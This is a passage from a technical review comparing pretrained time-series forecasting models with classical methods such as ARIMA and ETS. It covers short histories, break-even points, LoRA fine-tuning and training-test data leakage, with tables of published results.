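The network first trained for about a day on roughly ten million simulated series of many kinds. It then trained for nine more minutes on series simulated from three kinds of standard models fitted to US economic data: Bayesian vector autoregressions, models with a few common factors, and ARIMA. This second stage is a form of fine-tuning in which the real data affect training only through the fitted models. When the network forecasts, it receives up to ten years of monthly observations as context.

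Training on series simulated from fitted models lets the network combine several models' assumptions with the broad patterns from its first stage, but it adds no new information about the economy. However many artificial series are drawn from ten years of data, they all inherit the errors of the models behind them. Carriero and colleagues also used only data published by each forecast date, as first released, so that the model could not learn from the outcomes it was asked to forecast.

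On FRED-MD, a collection of monthly US economic series, the model beat an AR(1) in about 80% of the combinations of series and horizon, and in 86% one month ahead. It also outperformed a Bayesian vector autoregression and a factor model, and beat Chronos-2 in most direct comparisons. These win counts don't show how much smaller the errors were. An AR(1) is also a modest baseline, so the results against the Bayesian model and Chronos-2 are better evidence that a tailored prior can make up for a network about a hundred times smaller.

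### How much context is enough?

A pretrained model can forecast from a history of almost any length, but its accuracy still depends on that length. Meyer and colleagues tested the pretrained model t0 on 12 datasets from GIFT-Eval, giving it only the most recent part of each history, from 64 to 8,192 points. The loss was within 5% of its full-context value with 1,024 points and within 1% with 4,096.

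With a history of 64 points, the loss rose by 42% for hourly series but only 3.7% for series recorded daily or less often. As with fitted models, the number of seasonal cycles in the history matters more than the number of observations.

The 3.7% probably understates how much a short history reduces accuracy. Lowering the limit doesn't affect series that already have fewer points, and series with infrequent observations tend to be short. The average also includes a series of COVID-19 deaths for which the forecast improved by 22% when the model received the last 64 days instead of all 182. Deaths followed a different pattern early in the pandemic, so the older data made the forecast worse, as sales from before a competitor's closure could. The shortest context in this experiment would cover more than five years of monthly data, so the results are a poor guide for a company with 24 or 36 months.

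Gaps in the history also reduce accuracy. When Meyer and colleagues deleted half of the points at random, t0's loss rose by 31%, and deleting three-quarters raised it by 56%. Deleting the same number in continuous blocks raised it less, by 28% and 42%, probably because blocks leave most patches intact while scattered gaps affect nearly all of them. Chronos-2's loss rose by only 27% when three-quarters of the points were missing at random. This suggests that a few missing months in a company's history are a smaller problem for a pretrained model than a history that starts late, though the test deleted points from much longer records than the company's.

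*Evaluating Accuracy and Probabilistic Reliability of Zero-Shot Time Series Foundation Models* (Michael, Symeonides and Trihinas, 2026) tests six pretrained models with different lengths of history and concludes that the transformer-based ones stop improving beyond a certain length. It uses only three series. The table gives one model's error on each, as a percentage of the average size of the forecast and the outcome.

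| Series | Model | Short context | Error | Longer context | Error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vehicles at a junction, every second | TimesFM | 180 seconds | 36% | 1,260 seconds | 21% |
| Polish electricity demand, hourly | Chronos-2 | 120 hours | 6.7% | 624 hours | 4.4% |
| US share fund, daily prices | TiRex | 25 days | 1.40% | 509 days | 1.26% |

The clearest sign of saturation is in the traffic series, where the error of TimesFM, a predecessor of TimesFM-3, rose again from 21% to 22.5% when the context nearly doubled to 2,460 seconds. A rise of 1.5 points for one model on two hours of traffic is weak evidence for a general limit. In the electricity series, the short context covers five days and the longer one 26, so only the longer one contains full weeks. The prediction intervals also improved with the longer context. The share of outcomes outside the 80% interval was 17 percentage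 points away from the expected 20% with five days of history, and 4 points away with 26 days.

The share fund is the only one of these series with a context as short as the company's, and the model forecast it almost as well from 25 prices as from 509. But daily share prices behave much like a random walk, so older prices would be of little help to any method. A product with a December peak is harder to forecast, because the model can't distinguish a yearly cycle from a single good month until it has data from a second December.

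Extending an already long context brings diminishing gains. Yehya and colleagues trained separate networks for contexts of 1,024, 2,048 and 4,096 points and found a large improvement from the first doubling and a smaller one from the second. Monthly business data will almost never reach these lengths, but hourly data passes 1,024 points in about six weeks.

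## When does a model fitted to the series beat a pretrained one?

Once a pretrained model has enough context, more history improves its forecasts very little. A fitted model keeps improving, because its estimation error shrinks as the record grows, so at some length it may catch up. That length is the break-even point. Suppose the pretrained model's expected squared error exceeds the noise variance by A, whatever the length of the record. The fitted model's excess is B + C/T, where B comes from its wrong form and C/T from estimation. The two are equal when

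T = C/(A − B)

A regression with a trend and monthly dummies has 13 parameters, so if the noise has a standard deviation of 10 units, C is roughly 1,300. If A is 20 and B is 5, the regression matches the pretrained model after 87 months. If A is 10, it needs 260 months, and if A is below 5, the regression never matches the pretrained model. Lowering A from 20 to 10 reduces the pretrained model's total squared error by only 8% but triples the break-even point. Break-even points should therefore differ widely between series and be hard to predict.

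### Thirty datasets and six training sizes

Jerome and Simon (2026), in *When Do Foundation Models Pay Off*, measured break-even points on 30 public datasets, ranging in length from 44 quarterly values to half a million wind farm readings. They reduced each dataset to one series, usually by averaging up to 50 rescaled series when the dataset contained several. They used the first 60% of each series for training and the last 20% for testing.

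Jerome and Simon fitted seasonal naive, ETS, ARIMA and gradient-boosted trees to the most recent 2%, 5%, 10%, 20%, 50% and 100% of the training data. At each size they compared the best of these four methods with the best of six pretrained models used zero-shot. The six were versions of Chronos-Bolt from Amazon, Moirai from Salesforce and Lag-Llama, all from 2024. The table uses their term, "classical", for all four fitted methods.

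| Result | Datasets | Break-even point, in training observations |
|---|---|---|
| Pretrained model ahead at every training size | 16 | None |
| Classical method ahead with at most 5% of the training data | 6 | 21 to 6,324 |
| Classical method ahead only with 20% or more | 8 | 24 to 22,177 |

Pretrained models were more accurate at every history length on hourly electricity use, road traffic and pedestrian counts, which repeat strongly from day to day. Classical methods won with only a short history on smooth, slowly changing series such as exchange rates and US economic indicators, where simple extrapolation is hard to beat. Jerome and Simon had instead expected classical methods to catch up early on noisy series, because these contain no pattern for a pretrained model to recognise.

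The monthly results are the most relevant to the company with 36 months of sales. In all five monthly datasets, a classical method beat the pretrained models once it had all the training data.

| Monthly series | Training months | Break-even point | MASE, best pretrained model | MASE, best classical method |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| M4 competition | 46 | 46 | 0.357 | 0.351 (ARIMA) |
| M3 competition | 49 | 24 | 2.061 | 0.602 (ARIMA) |
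| Hospital | 50 | 25 | 1.218 | 0.831 (ETS) |
| Tourism | 145 | 29 | 1.364 | 1.108 (seasonal naive) |
| US economic indicators | 436 | 21 | 0.638 | 0.594 (ETS) |

These five series are averages, and averaging cancels much of the noise that a single product's series would have. The three shortest series also had test periods long enough for only one forecast each, so a gap as large as the one on M3 could come from one unusual year.

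### A rule for short seasonal series

Jerome and Simon propose a rule that needs no trial forecasts. If a series has fewer than 700 training observations and at least slight seasonality, they recommend starting with a zero-shot forecast, skipping fine-tuning, and comparing again with classical methods as data accumulate. They count seasonality as at least slight when the seasonal pattern explains 5% or more of the variation around the trend.

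Ten of the 30 datasets meet both conditions. With less than 20% of the training data, no classical method beat the pretrained models on any of the ten, but on six of them no classical method was run. Jerome and Simon did not run classical methods on fewer than 15 observations or less than one seasonal cycle. With all the training data, classical methods led on four of the ten, which are the monthly series other than the economic indicators.

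Jerome and Simon describe their threshold of 700 training observations as a rough figure. They chose it to include a series with 579, and the next longest series has 4,383, so any threshold between those two would have fitted their data equally well.

For series the rule doesn't cover, Jerome and Simon tried to predict the type of result from each series' length, seasonality, noise and autocorrelation. A model trained on 29 datasets and tested on the remaining one was right 40.0% of the time, compared with 53.3% for always guessing that the pretrained models would lead throughout. For these series, they recommend a trial on 5% to 10% of the data.

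### What the break-even points leave out

Jerome and Simon varied only the amount of data used to estimate the classical methods' parameters. Every method then forecast from the whole history up to the test period. When ARIMA's parameters were estimated from 24 months of the M3 series, both ARIMA and the pretrained models still forecast from about 65 months of history. A break-even point of 24 months in this study therefore doesn't apply to a company that has only 24 months of data. The study can't show how either kind of method performs with a short history, and Jerome and Simon leave that test to future work.

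The design also distorts some break-even points. Seasonal naive has no parameters to estimate, so its forecast is the same at every training size. It was the best classical method on the tourism series, where the reported break-even point is 29 months. That figure is only a result of the minimum of 15 observations, because the same forecast would have beaten the pretrained models at any training size. Seasonal naive was also the best classical method, given all the training data, on three of the six datasets with an early break-even.

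Other choices also put the classical methods at a disadvantage. Jerome and Simon fitted ETS and ARIMA to at most the latest 200 training observations and allowed seasonal cycles of at most 24 steps. One of the 16 datasets on which pretrained models led throughout is a weekly record of flu-like illness, whose 52-week cycle neither ETS nor ARIMA could represent under that limit. Comparing the classical methods with the best of six pretrained models also favored the pretrained models, because a forecaster rarely knows in advance which of the six will be best.

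### The same short record for every method

Ebrahim and colleagues gave TimesFM-3 and the classical methods the same history. They simulated series from nine known processes, so TimesFM-3 could not have seen the series before. Four were ARIMA processes, one of them seasonal, and one was a seasonal ETS process. The others were a level with a sudden jump, logistic growth, occasional sales with many zeros, and an autoregression with changing volatility. For each process they generated 200 series at each of four lengths (24, 48, 96 and 200 months) and forecast the next 12 months. They fixed the processes, methods and tests before making any forecasts.

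The classical methods were automatic ETS, automatic ARIMA, Theta, seasonal naive and the average of the first three. They received the true seasonal cycle, while TimesFM-3 received only the numbers. Ebrahim and colleagues expected ETS and ARIMA to beat TimesFM-3 on the processes those models describe correctly, by the widest margin at 24 months. Instead, TimesFM-3 beat them on the two seasonal processes at 24 months. The table gives the average MASE.

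| Process and months of history | Seasonal naive | Automatic ETS | Automatic ARIMA | TimesFM-3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Seasonal ARIMA, 24 | 1.03 | 3.60 | 2.28 | 1.32 |
| Seasonal ARIMA, 48 | 1.02 | 1.72 | 1.01 | 1.30 |
| Seasonal ARIMA, 96 | 1.01 | 2.41 | 0.89 | 1.12 |
| Seasonal ARIMA, 200 | 1.05 | 1.09 | 0.89 | 1.16 |
| Seasonal ETS, 24 | 1.14 | 3.03 | 1.57 | 1.15 |
| Seasonal ETS, 48 | 1.11 | 0.74 | 0.72 | 0.82 |
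| Seasonal ETS, 96 | 1.08 | 0.76 | 0.73 | 0.76 |
| Seasonal ETS, 200 | 1.04 | 0.68 | 0.63 | 0.69 |

An ETS model fitted to 24 months of data from an ETS process had 2.7 times the error of the seasonal naive forecast. With 48 months or more, ARIMA's error was 21% to 24% below TimesFM-3's on the seasonal ARIMA process and 4% to 12% below it on the ETS process. The company has 36 months of data, which is between the two shortest lengths tested, so the length at which a fitted model starts to beat a pretrained one on its series could be shorter or longer than that.

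Ebrahim and colleagues gave TimesFM-3 the month of the year through two extra variables, but it did not catch up, and its error rose in seven of the eight seasonal cases. The choice of software also affected the error. The ETS figure of 2.41 at 96 months comes from a Python package whose parameter search went wrong, while a standard R package had an error of 1.04 on the same series.

### Correct but not estimable

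A model is correct if it has the same form as the process that generated the data, and estimable if the history is long enough to give useful estimates of its parameters. ETS was correct for the ETS process at every history length, but it was not estimable from two seasonal cycles.

The failure at 24 months came from omitting seasonality, not from overfitting. The software didn't choose a seasonal ETS model for any of the 200 series from the ETS process, or a seasonal ARIMA model for any series from either process, so it forecast series with strong seasonal swings as if they had none. At 48 months it chose seasonal models for nearly every series.

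ETS behaved this way because the software chooses between models using AICc, which penalizes models for having more parameters. A seasonal ETS model without a trend has 15 parameters, including the noise variance, and the simplest ETS model has three. With 24 observations, the penalty is 90 for the seasonal model and 7 for the simple one. To make up the difference, the seasonal model would have to cut the average squared error on the history by a factor of about 30. The seasonal swings in the simulation were large, typically 10 units either side of the average against noise of 2 units, but not large enough for that. The penalty usually helps prevent fitting noise, but here it led the software to choose a model that left out a real seasonal pattern.

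Seasonal naive avoids the problem because a forecaster who knows that the data are monthly can impose the cycle without estimating it. With two cycles of strongly seasonal data, this prior knowledge was more useful than the correct model.

Ebrahim and colleagues also separated the error from choosing a model from the error from estimating its coefficients. They fitted ARIMA models with the true orders (the right number of lags, differences and error terms), so that only the coefficients had to be estimated. These models beat TimesFM-3 in 15 of the 16 combinations of ARIMA process and series length. On the simplest process, an AR(1) with 24 observations, the MASE was 1.35 with the true orders, 1.42 for TimesFM-3 and 1.49 for automatic ARIMA. Across the three non-seasonal ARIMA processes at that length, having to choose the orders raised ARIMA's error by 10% to 14%.

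Much of TimesFM-3's advantage over ARIMA on short non-seasonal series therefore came from ARIMA's automatic choice of orders, not from its parameter estimation. A forecaster with good reason to expect an AR(1) could fit one to 24 observations and do slightly better than the pretrained model. With 24 months of history, the software failed to find a stable solution for the seasonal ARIMA model on 156 of the 200 series, even when the orders were known.

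### How bad can it get?

TimesFM-3's error was rarely far above that of the best method. For each of the 36 combinations of process and length, Ebrahim and colleagues divided each method's error by the lowest error for that combination, so the best method has a ratio of 1.

| Method | Median ratio | Worst ratio |
|---|---|---|
| TimesFM-3 | 1.01 | 1.31 |
| Automatic ARIMA | 1.03 | 2.22 |
| Average of Theta, ETS and ARIMA | 1.11 | 3.00 |
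| Automatic ETS | 1.19 | 3.50 |
| Seasonal naive | 1.20 | 5.65 |
| Theta | 1.25 | 4.69 |

ARIMA was nearly as good in a typical case, but its worst case was much worse. A company that forecasts hundreds of products without checking each one may care more about the worst case. Ebrahim and colleagues chose this summary after they had settled their plan, and it depends on which methods are compared. ARIMA's worst ratio came from the seasonal ARIMA process at 24 months, where the best method was seasonal naive with the true cycle.

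In a further test, with parameters drawn at random for each series, the classical methods had to detect seasonality from the data. They could not do so from 24 months, so seasonal naive lost its advantage. ARIMA's worst ratio fell to 1.58, about the same as TimesFM-3's 1.55, although ARIMA's forecasts for that case had not improved. TimesFM-3's advantage in the worst case therefore came partly from comparing ARIMA with a method that was given the cycle.

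The result also doesn't hold for pretrained models in general. The worst ratio was 2.18 for TimesFM-2.5 (the previous version), 2.24 for TiRex, 2.75 for Chronos-2 and 3.06 for Chronos-Bolt. So TimesFM-2.5 and TiRex were about as risky as automatic ARIMA, and the two Chronos models were riskier.

TimesFM-3 handled sudden jumps well. In these series the level jumped by ten times the noise 70% of the way through the history, as the company's sales might after a competitor closes. The classical methods treated the jump as noise, so their 80% intervals were too wide and contained at least 97% of outcomes. TimesFM-3's intervals were about half as wide and contained 83% to 89%. Averaged over all processes, its 80% intervals contained 80% to 83% of outcomes at every length, but the figure ranged from 58% to 92% across individual combinations of process and length.

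For products that sell only occasionally, TimesFM-3's lower error was misleading. Demand was zero in about 70% of periods, and TimesFM-3's MASE was 22% to 27% lower than that of the best general classical method. Forecasting zero for every period gave an even lower MASE, because absolute error is lowest when the forecast equals the median outcome, which is usually zero for these products. A company that set its stock levels by TimesFM-3's forecasts or by the zero forecast would keep running out.

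ARIMA overtook TimesFM-3 on worst ratio when Ebrahim and colleagues extended the forecasts to 48 months, with 1.41 against 1.80 for months 25 to 48. That comparison excludes the logistic process, on which the pretrained models had a more serious problem. The simulated growth had already levelled off near 200 when the forecast began, but TimesFM-3's average forecast fell to 128 by month 48, and TimesFM-2.5 and Chronos-2 also forecast declines. A seasonal naive forecast, which here just repeated the last value, had about an eighth of TimesFM-3's error.

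The company would also need a separate agreement to use TimesFM-3 in its business, because Google's licence for the weights covers only non-commercial use. The licences for TimesFM-2.5 and Chronos-2 allow commercial use.

### Short histories of real series

Simulated series are cleaner than real ones, so Ebrahim and colleagues also shortened real histories. They took 1,000 monthly series from the M4 competition, gave each method only the last 24, 48 or 96 months, and forecast the competition's 18-month test period. They always calculated the MASE divisor from the full history, so that only the information available to the methods changes.

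| Method | Last 24 months | Last 48 months | Last 96 months | Full history |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TiRex | 1.027 | 0.956 | 0.949 | 0.916 |
| TimesFM-3 | 1.046 | 0.961 | 0.942 | 0.929 |
| Average of Theta, ETS and ARIMA | 1.096 | 0.955 | 0.947 | 0.929 |
| Automatic ARIMA | 1.175 | 1.019 | 0.979 | 0.939 |
| Seasonal naive | 1.306 | 1.306 | 1.306 | 1.306 |

With 24 months of history, TimesFM-3's error was 11% lower than ARIMA's and 5% lower than the classical average's. With 48 months, the classical average was about as accurate as TimesFM-3. The pretrained models may have been trained on some of the M4 series, which would make them look more accurate than they are. Even so, the pattern matches the simulation, where their advantage was also mainly in histories of two seasonal cycles.

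Unlike in the simulation, seasonal naive was the worst method at every length, probably because most real series have weaker seasonal patterns than the simulated ones and have trends that the method ignores. The classical average beat each of its members at 24 months, while in the simulation a single failing member often made it inaccurate. A forecaster with 24 months of real data and no access to a pretrained model would lose only about 5% by averaging three standard methods, less than by relying on ARIMA alone.

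### Economic series

Pretrained models have less to add in economics, where forecasters have long records of many related series and already use strong priors. *Macroeconomic Forecasting with Large Language Models* (Carriero, Pettenuzzo and Shekhar, 2025) compared five pretrained forecasting networks from 2024 (not chatbots, despite the title) with economists' usual methods, including a vector autoregression with Minnesota-type priors and a factor model. The comparison used 120 monthly US series. Each forecast for 1985 to 2019 used data back to 1960, so even the first had 25 years of history.

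The table gives each model's root mean squared error divided by that of an AR(1), for the median series and for the series on which the model did worst.

| Model | Median, 1 month ahead | Worst series, 1 month ahead | Median, 12 months ahead | Worst series, 12 months ahead |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Factor model | 0.97 | 1.10 | 1.00 | 1.13 |
| Bayesian vector autoregression | 0.98 | 1.16 | 1.00 | 1.16 |
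| Moirai, largest version | 1.00 | 1.44 | 1.00 | 1.32 |
| TimesFM, first version | 1.01 | 1.48 | 1.00 | 1.44 |
| Lag-Llama | 1.02 | 7.27 | 1.01 | 2.43 |

When forecasting a year ahead, no model beat the AR(1) on the median series. The models differed in their worst cases, where the pretrained ones occasionally made forecasts that were obviously implausible to an economist. Their errors varied most on very persistent series, such as the gaps between interest rates. In later simulations, by contrast, TimesFM-3 had the best worst-case performance of all the methods. Different models and competitors explain at least part of this contrast, since a Bayesian vector autoregression does not fail the way automatic ETS does with two seasonal cycles.

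TimesFM-3 is a much newer model, but it has shown no clear lead on economic series either. Ebrahim and colleagues tested it on US data from 2025 and 2026, which are too recent to be in its documented training data, and found no significant difference between it and the main classical methods.

Results are similar for shorter economic records. In *Generalisation Bounds of Zero-Shot Economic Forecasting using Time Series Foundation Models*, Jetwiriyanon, Susnjak and Ranathunga (2025) tested Chronos, TimeGPT and Moirai on GDP growth, which is published only four times a year. Without fine-tuning, the models matched or beat classical ones. Their accuracy fell during rapid shocks but recovered faster than the classical models' accuracy did.

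### Does fine-tuning help with little data?

A forecaster might hope to combine both approaches by fine-tuning a pretrained model on the company's own sales. Full fine-tuning adjusts every weight, which for a network with hundreds of millions of weights invites overfitting. Low-rank adaptation, or LoRA, adjusts far fewer. It freezes each chosen weight matrix W and replaces it with

W + B × A

where B is a tall, narrow matrix and A is a short, wide one, and only these two change in training. If W has 1,000 rows and 1,000 columns and the narrow side has a width of 8, training adjusts 16,000 numbers instead of a million.

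Jerome and Simon found that LoRA rarely helped. With all the training data, it improved the best zero-shot result by more than 5% on 3 of the 30 datasets and worsened it by more than 5% on 11. The worst results came from short series, with error rising by 52% on weekly M4 data, 51% on monthly M4 data and 28% on quarterly M3 data. When they fully fine-tuned the largest Moirai model, which has 311 million weights, on 24 months of the hospital series, its MASE rose from 1.2 to more than 20.

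Laglil, Pracca and colleagues (2026) appear to reach the opposite conclusion in *Foundation Models and Fine-Tuning*. They fine-tuned Chronos-2 and a much smaller model, TTM-R3, on the datasets of the GIFT-Eval benchmark, and they report in the abstract that fine-tuning consistently improves accuracy over zero-shot forecasting. Their results by dataset size differ from this summary. The table gives the loss of Chronos-2 relative to the seasonal naive forecast.

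| Datasets | Zero-shot | LoRA, all training data | LoRA, 20% of training data | Full fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Smallest third | 0.423 | 0.477 | 0.471 | 0.577 |
| Middle third | 0.364 | 0.357 | 0.394 | 0.387 |
| Largest third | 0.310 | 0.301 | 0.330 | 0.322 |

On the smallest datasets, every kind of fine-tuning made Chronos-2 worse, by 11% to 36%. LoRA with all the training data improved it by only 2% to 3% on the larger ones. For TTM-R3, full fine-tuning changed the loss by less than 2% in every group, and LoRA raised it on the small and medium datasets. Both studies found little or no benefit from fine-tuning on small datasets.

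Laglil and colleagues grouped the results for Chronos-2 into 15 combinations of field and horizon. Zero-shot forecasting was best in only five, which is the basis for the claim that fine-tuning gives consistent gains. But each combination compared zero-shot forecasting with three kinds of fine-tuning, and a forecaster can't know in advance which kind will be best. Always using LoRA with all the training data would beat zero-shot forecasting in eight combinations, lose in six and tie in one.

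The rest of the disagreement comes mostly from different definitions of a dataset. Jerome and Simon averaged the hospital data into one series with 50 months for training. Laglil and colleagues used the whole collection, with 64,428 observations from more than 700 series. Each series is just as short, but the network can learn what the series have in common, as with pooling. On the health datasets as a group, LoRA cut Chronos-2's loss by 5% but raised TTM-R3's by 32%.

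The training settings also differed. Jerome and Simon's learning rate for LoRA, which controls the size of each adjustment to the weights, was 50 times higher than Laglil and colleagues'. Jerome and Simon also based each adjustment on one randomly chosen stretch of the series, whereas Laglil and colleagues used 32 for Chronos-2. Large adjustments based on single stretches of a noisy series could well damage a network that was already forecasting accurately. Neither study varied these settings, so it's unclear how much of the 52% a gentler procedure would have avoided.

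The amount of data also matters for economic series. Carriero and colleagues fine-tuned TimesFM and Moirai on their US series and froze most of the weights, leaving about 10 million to adjust. Accuracy was similar or slightly better, and fine-tuning took about ten hours of computing per model. When they adjusted all of Moirai's weights, it overfitted badly.

The Bank for International Settlements (BIS), which is owned by central banks, had far more data for the same purpose. Slides from BIS (2026) show that about 60% of Moirai's original training data concern energy and only 0.1% economics and finance. The bank fine-tuned Moirai on macroeconomic data from 80 countries to make a model called BISTRO. *Introducing BISTRO* (2026) reports that it performs well against traditional econometric benchmarks. In the bank's article *BISTRO*, the model correctly forecast that the inflation surge of 2021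 would persist, while standard benchmarks projected a return to the average. This is only one episode, and the developers evaluated their own model. Still, using a large collection of related series to fill a known gap in Moirai's training data is a much more promising use of fine-tuning than adapting a network to a single short record.

The company's 40 products have 36 months of data each, or 1,440 observations in total. That would be among the smallest datasets in the study by Laglil and colleagues, where every kind of fine-tuning made Chronos-2 worse.

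## Do the gains of pretrained models hold on data they cannot have seen?

Most of the real series in the previous comparisons come from public archives. Developers of pretrained models collect training data from the same archives, so a model may have trained on the values it is later tested on. Its apparent skill on a short series may then be memorization. A classical method with 24 months of history has to estimate December's seasonal effect from two Decembers, but a network that trained on the whole series may have memorized the later ones too.

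The company gains nothing from such memory, because its sales figures have never been public. Suppose a pretrained model cuts the error by 5% on new series and by 20% on series from its training data. If 60% of a benchmark's series were in the training data, the benchmark would show an average gain of 14%, while the company would get 5%.

### Memory, correlated series and familiarity

Meyer, Kaltenpoth and colleagues (2025) distinguish two forms of leakage in *Rethinking Evaluation in the Era of Time Series Foundation Models*. In direct leakage, the training data included the test data. In indirect leakage, the training data included other series that moved with the test series over the same period. For example, a model trained on German share prices up to December 2020 has learned the shape of the pandemic crash and can reproduce it when asked to "forecast" US prices for spring 2020.

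A model can also be familiar with a domain. If it was trained on years of Wikipedia page views, it has learned how such series usually behave, and that knowledge still applies to page views from a later year. This familiarity helps the company only if its sales resemble the training series. Leakage raises a benchmark score without helping the company, since no training data come from the company's future. The label "zero-shot" covers all these cases because it doesn't specify what information a model received before the test, as *Tracing the Evidence Behind Zero-Shot Time-Series Forecasting* (Kong, Liu and colleagues, 2026) points out.

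### How common is overlap?

Meyer and colleagues traced how the developers of 22 pretrained models had used 401 datasets. Only about 24 of the datasets (6%) had never been used to train or fine-tune any of the models. Lag-Llama's developers, for example, trained it on Australian electricity demand, while the developers of Chronos and TimesFM held out the same data for testing.

The 6% is a strict count, because one model's training data can still be a fair test for another. *TSFMAudit* (Li, Xie and colleagues, 2026) compared 137 datasets with each model's documented training sources and found 12 in the sources of TimesFM-2.0, 19 in those of Chronos and 132 in those of the first Moirai. The 137 include a public collection meant for training, so these counts overstate the overlap with benchmarks, but they show how much the overlap varies between models.

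Dataset names don't reliably show whether datasets overlap. One dataset called "Elecdemand" is part of the Australian electricity data with every value divided by 1,000. Two ride-sharing datasets cite the same source and year, but one contains Uber trips and the other Lyft trips. Meyer and colleagues also list Melbourne pedestrian counts among Moirai's training data. Jerome and Simon found pretrained models ahead at every history length on pedestrian counts, among other cases. Moirai was one of the models they tested, so memorization could explain part of that lead.

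### What can a leak be worth?

*GIFT-Eval* (2024), which introduced the benchmark, compares the original Moirai models, whose training data overlapped with the benchmark, with new versions trained without the overlap. The overlap was only 0.1% of the benchmark's data. Meyer and colleagues calculate that the original models' average percentage error was 8 points lower at short horizons, 15 at medium and 29 at long. The advantage grew with model size, from 4 points for the smallest Moirai to 34 for the largest. On Seattle traffic at a medium horizon, the largest model's error was 33% with the overlap and 85% without it.

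These figures are weaker evidence than they look. The two sets of models were trained on different collections, so the overlap with the benchmark may not explain the whole difference. *GIFT-Eval* attributes the gain to data from the benchmark's training sets, so the original models may have learned from the earlier part of each series and not from the test values. Six pairs of results in Meyer and colleagues' table also appear under a second dataset, which suggests a copying error.

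Meyer and colleagues cite an experiment by Rodrigo and Ortiz on public transport in Madrid as an example of indirect leakage. A model trained on bus, road and train passenger numbers, but not on metro data, forecast the metro. Its average error was 248 when the training series extended into the test period and 439 when they stopped before it.

Meyer and colleagues then tested whether the effect survives when few training series carry the leaked information. They trained a small network on 484 series, seven of which were share indices other than the S&P 500, and forecast the S&P 500 for 2020. In one version, the data for the seven indices ended in December 2019, and in the other they included the pandemic crash. Up to 1 May, the error of the version that included the crash was 12% lower on average and lower in eight of ten training runs. After that, the two versions had equal errors. The test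 covers one target and one crash, and Meyer and colleagues say the size of the effect in real pretrained models is largely unknown.

### Thirteen methods on data from 2026

Hiding later values from a model's input does not remove anything it learned about them in training. *Time-Series Foundation Models That Understand Data Revisions* (2026) therefore counts a forecast as safe from direct exposure only if the model's weights were frozen before the outcomes existed. Moghadasi and Ghaderi (2026), in *A Later Test Set Is Not a New Domain*, designed such a test by ending every history on 31 December 2025 and forecasting the following 48 hours, 14 days, 13 weeks or 8 months, depending on the series. They compared four classical methods, three machine-learning methods trained separately on each group of series, and six pretrained models.

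The table compares the best classical and the best pretrained method in each group by MASE.

| Group | Series | Best classical method | Best pretrained model | Pretrained model's gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wikipedia page views, daily | 500 | 0.928 (ARIMA) | 0.689 (TimesFM-3) | 25.8% |
| Wikipedia page views, weekly | 500 | 1.499 (Theta) | 1.073 (TimesFM-3) | 28.4% |
| Wikipedia page views, monthly | 500 | 0.746 (Theta) | 0.620 (Chronos-2) | 16.9% |
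| Weather, hourly | 300 | 1.191 (ARIMA) | 1.043 (Chronos-2) | 12.5% |
| Air quality, hourly | 379 | 1.024 (ARIMA) | 0.895 (Chronos-2) | 12.6% |
| Danish electricity, hourly | 46 | 1.045 (Theta) | 1.155 (Chronos-2) | −10.6% |
| Exchange rates, daily | 29 | 2.405 (seasonal naive) | 2.390 (Chronos-2) | Not significant |

Moghadasi and Ghaderi judged the methods by their average rank across the series in each group. Pretrained models ranked first on the Wikipedia, weather and air quality groups. Theta ranked first on electricity, although the best pretrained models were not significantly worse. On exchange rates, no method differed significantly from any other, including the seasonal naive forecast.

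The paper wrongly states that developers had published all six pretrained models before 1 January 2026. Google released TimesFM-3 on 31 August 2026, as Jain and Sen announced. The claim that TimesFM-3 had not trained on the test values rests on the developers' own account of its data. The model card, Google Research's *TimesFM 3.0 (PyTorch)*, gives cut-offs of November 2023 for Wikipedia page views and the end of 2022 for Google search trends. It lists no cut-off for the rest, which is GIFT-Eval's training collection and artificial data. Leaving out TimesFM-3 barely changes the results, because TimesFM-2.5 cuts the error on weekly page views by 27%.

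For the weekly page views, Moghadasi and Ghaderi also set the classical methods' seasonal cycle to one week instead of 52, because the search for a yearly ARIMA model ran out of memory. The classical methods therefore could not model a yearly pattern, which may account for part of the 28%.

### Is the Wikipedia gain familiarity?

According to the original TimesFM paper, *A decoder-only foundation model for time-series forecasting*, most of the model's real training data came from web searches and Wikipedia page visits. Moghadasi and Ghaderi suspect that this explains why the largest gains came on Wikipedia. To test this, they ranked the pretrained models against one another on identical series, so that the difficulty of the series could not affect the comparison. The TimesFM models ranked 0.53 places better than the Chronos models on Wikipedia, but only 0.09 places better elsewhere.

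This fits the explanation, but the effect is small. On weekly page views, Chronos-2 also beat the best classical method by 26%, only two points less than TimesFM-3. On monthly page views, Moirai ranked first and Chronos-2 was slightly ahead of both TimesFM models. Most of the gain on Wikipedia therefore doesn't depend on TimesFM's training data, though the other models may have trained on page views too.

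Moghadasi and Ghaderi also found that neither strong seasonality nor low noise explained the gains, but seven groups are too few to rule such causes out. The study used one forecast date per group and did not vary the length of the history, so it can't show whether the gains are larger for short records.

### Intervals that cover too little

The pretrained models' prediction intervals were too narrow. Averaged over the seven groups, the 80% intervals of the six pretrained models contained between 71% and 75% of outcomes, while those of ARIMA, ETS and Theta contained between 85% and 89%. If outcomes outside the interval fell above and below it equally often, a company that stocked up to the 90th percentile forecast by a model with 71% coverage would run out about 14.5% of the time instead of 10%.

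Moghadasi and Ghaderi describe this split as consistent across every domain, but it has exceptions. ARIMA's intervals covered only 72% of actual values on weather and 74% on electricity, while TimesFM-2.5's covered 82% on daily page views. TimesFM-3's intervals were also too narrow, covering 74% on average compared with 80% to 83% in the simulations.

### Economic data from 2025 and 2026

Ebrahim and colleagues tested TimesFM-3 on 101 monthly US economic series and found it about as accurate as the main classical methods. Each method forecast January 2025 to June 2026 from the previous 240 months. The table gives MASEs for the whole period and the coverage of the 80% intervals.

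| Method | Mean MASE | Median MASE | Coverage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Automatic ARIMA | 0.540 | 0.411 | 91% |
| TiRex | 0.556 | 0.439 | 86% |
| Average of Theta, ETS and ARIMA | 0.556 | 0.445 | 88% |
| Chronos-2 | 0.593 | 0.424 | 80% |
| TimesFM-3 | 0.607 | 0.426 | 84% |
| Seasonal naive | 0.896 | 0.664 | 91% |

TimesFM-3 significantly outperformed only seasonal naive. Its mean error was 12% higher than ARIMA's, but its median error was only 4% higher, because its forecasts for a few series were far off. For example, it extrapolated the 2024 cuts in short-term interest rates and forecast rates far below the actual ones.

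This test also relies on the disclosed training cut-offs, because Google released TimesFM-3 after the test period had ended. TimesFM-3 had no advantage over ARIMA, even though it may have trained on earlier years of the same series, which would normally help it. But 20 years of history was enough to estimate the classical methods' parameters without much difficulty, so the result doesn't contradict the pretrained models' lead on 24-month records.

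### Checking a leak value by value

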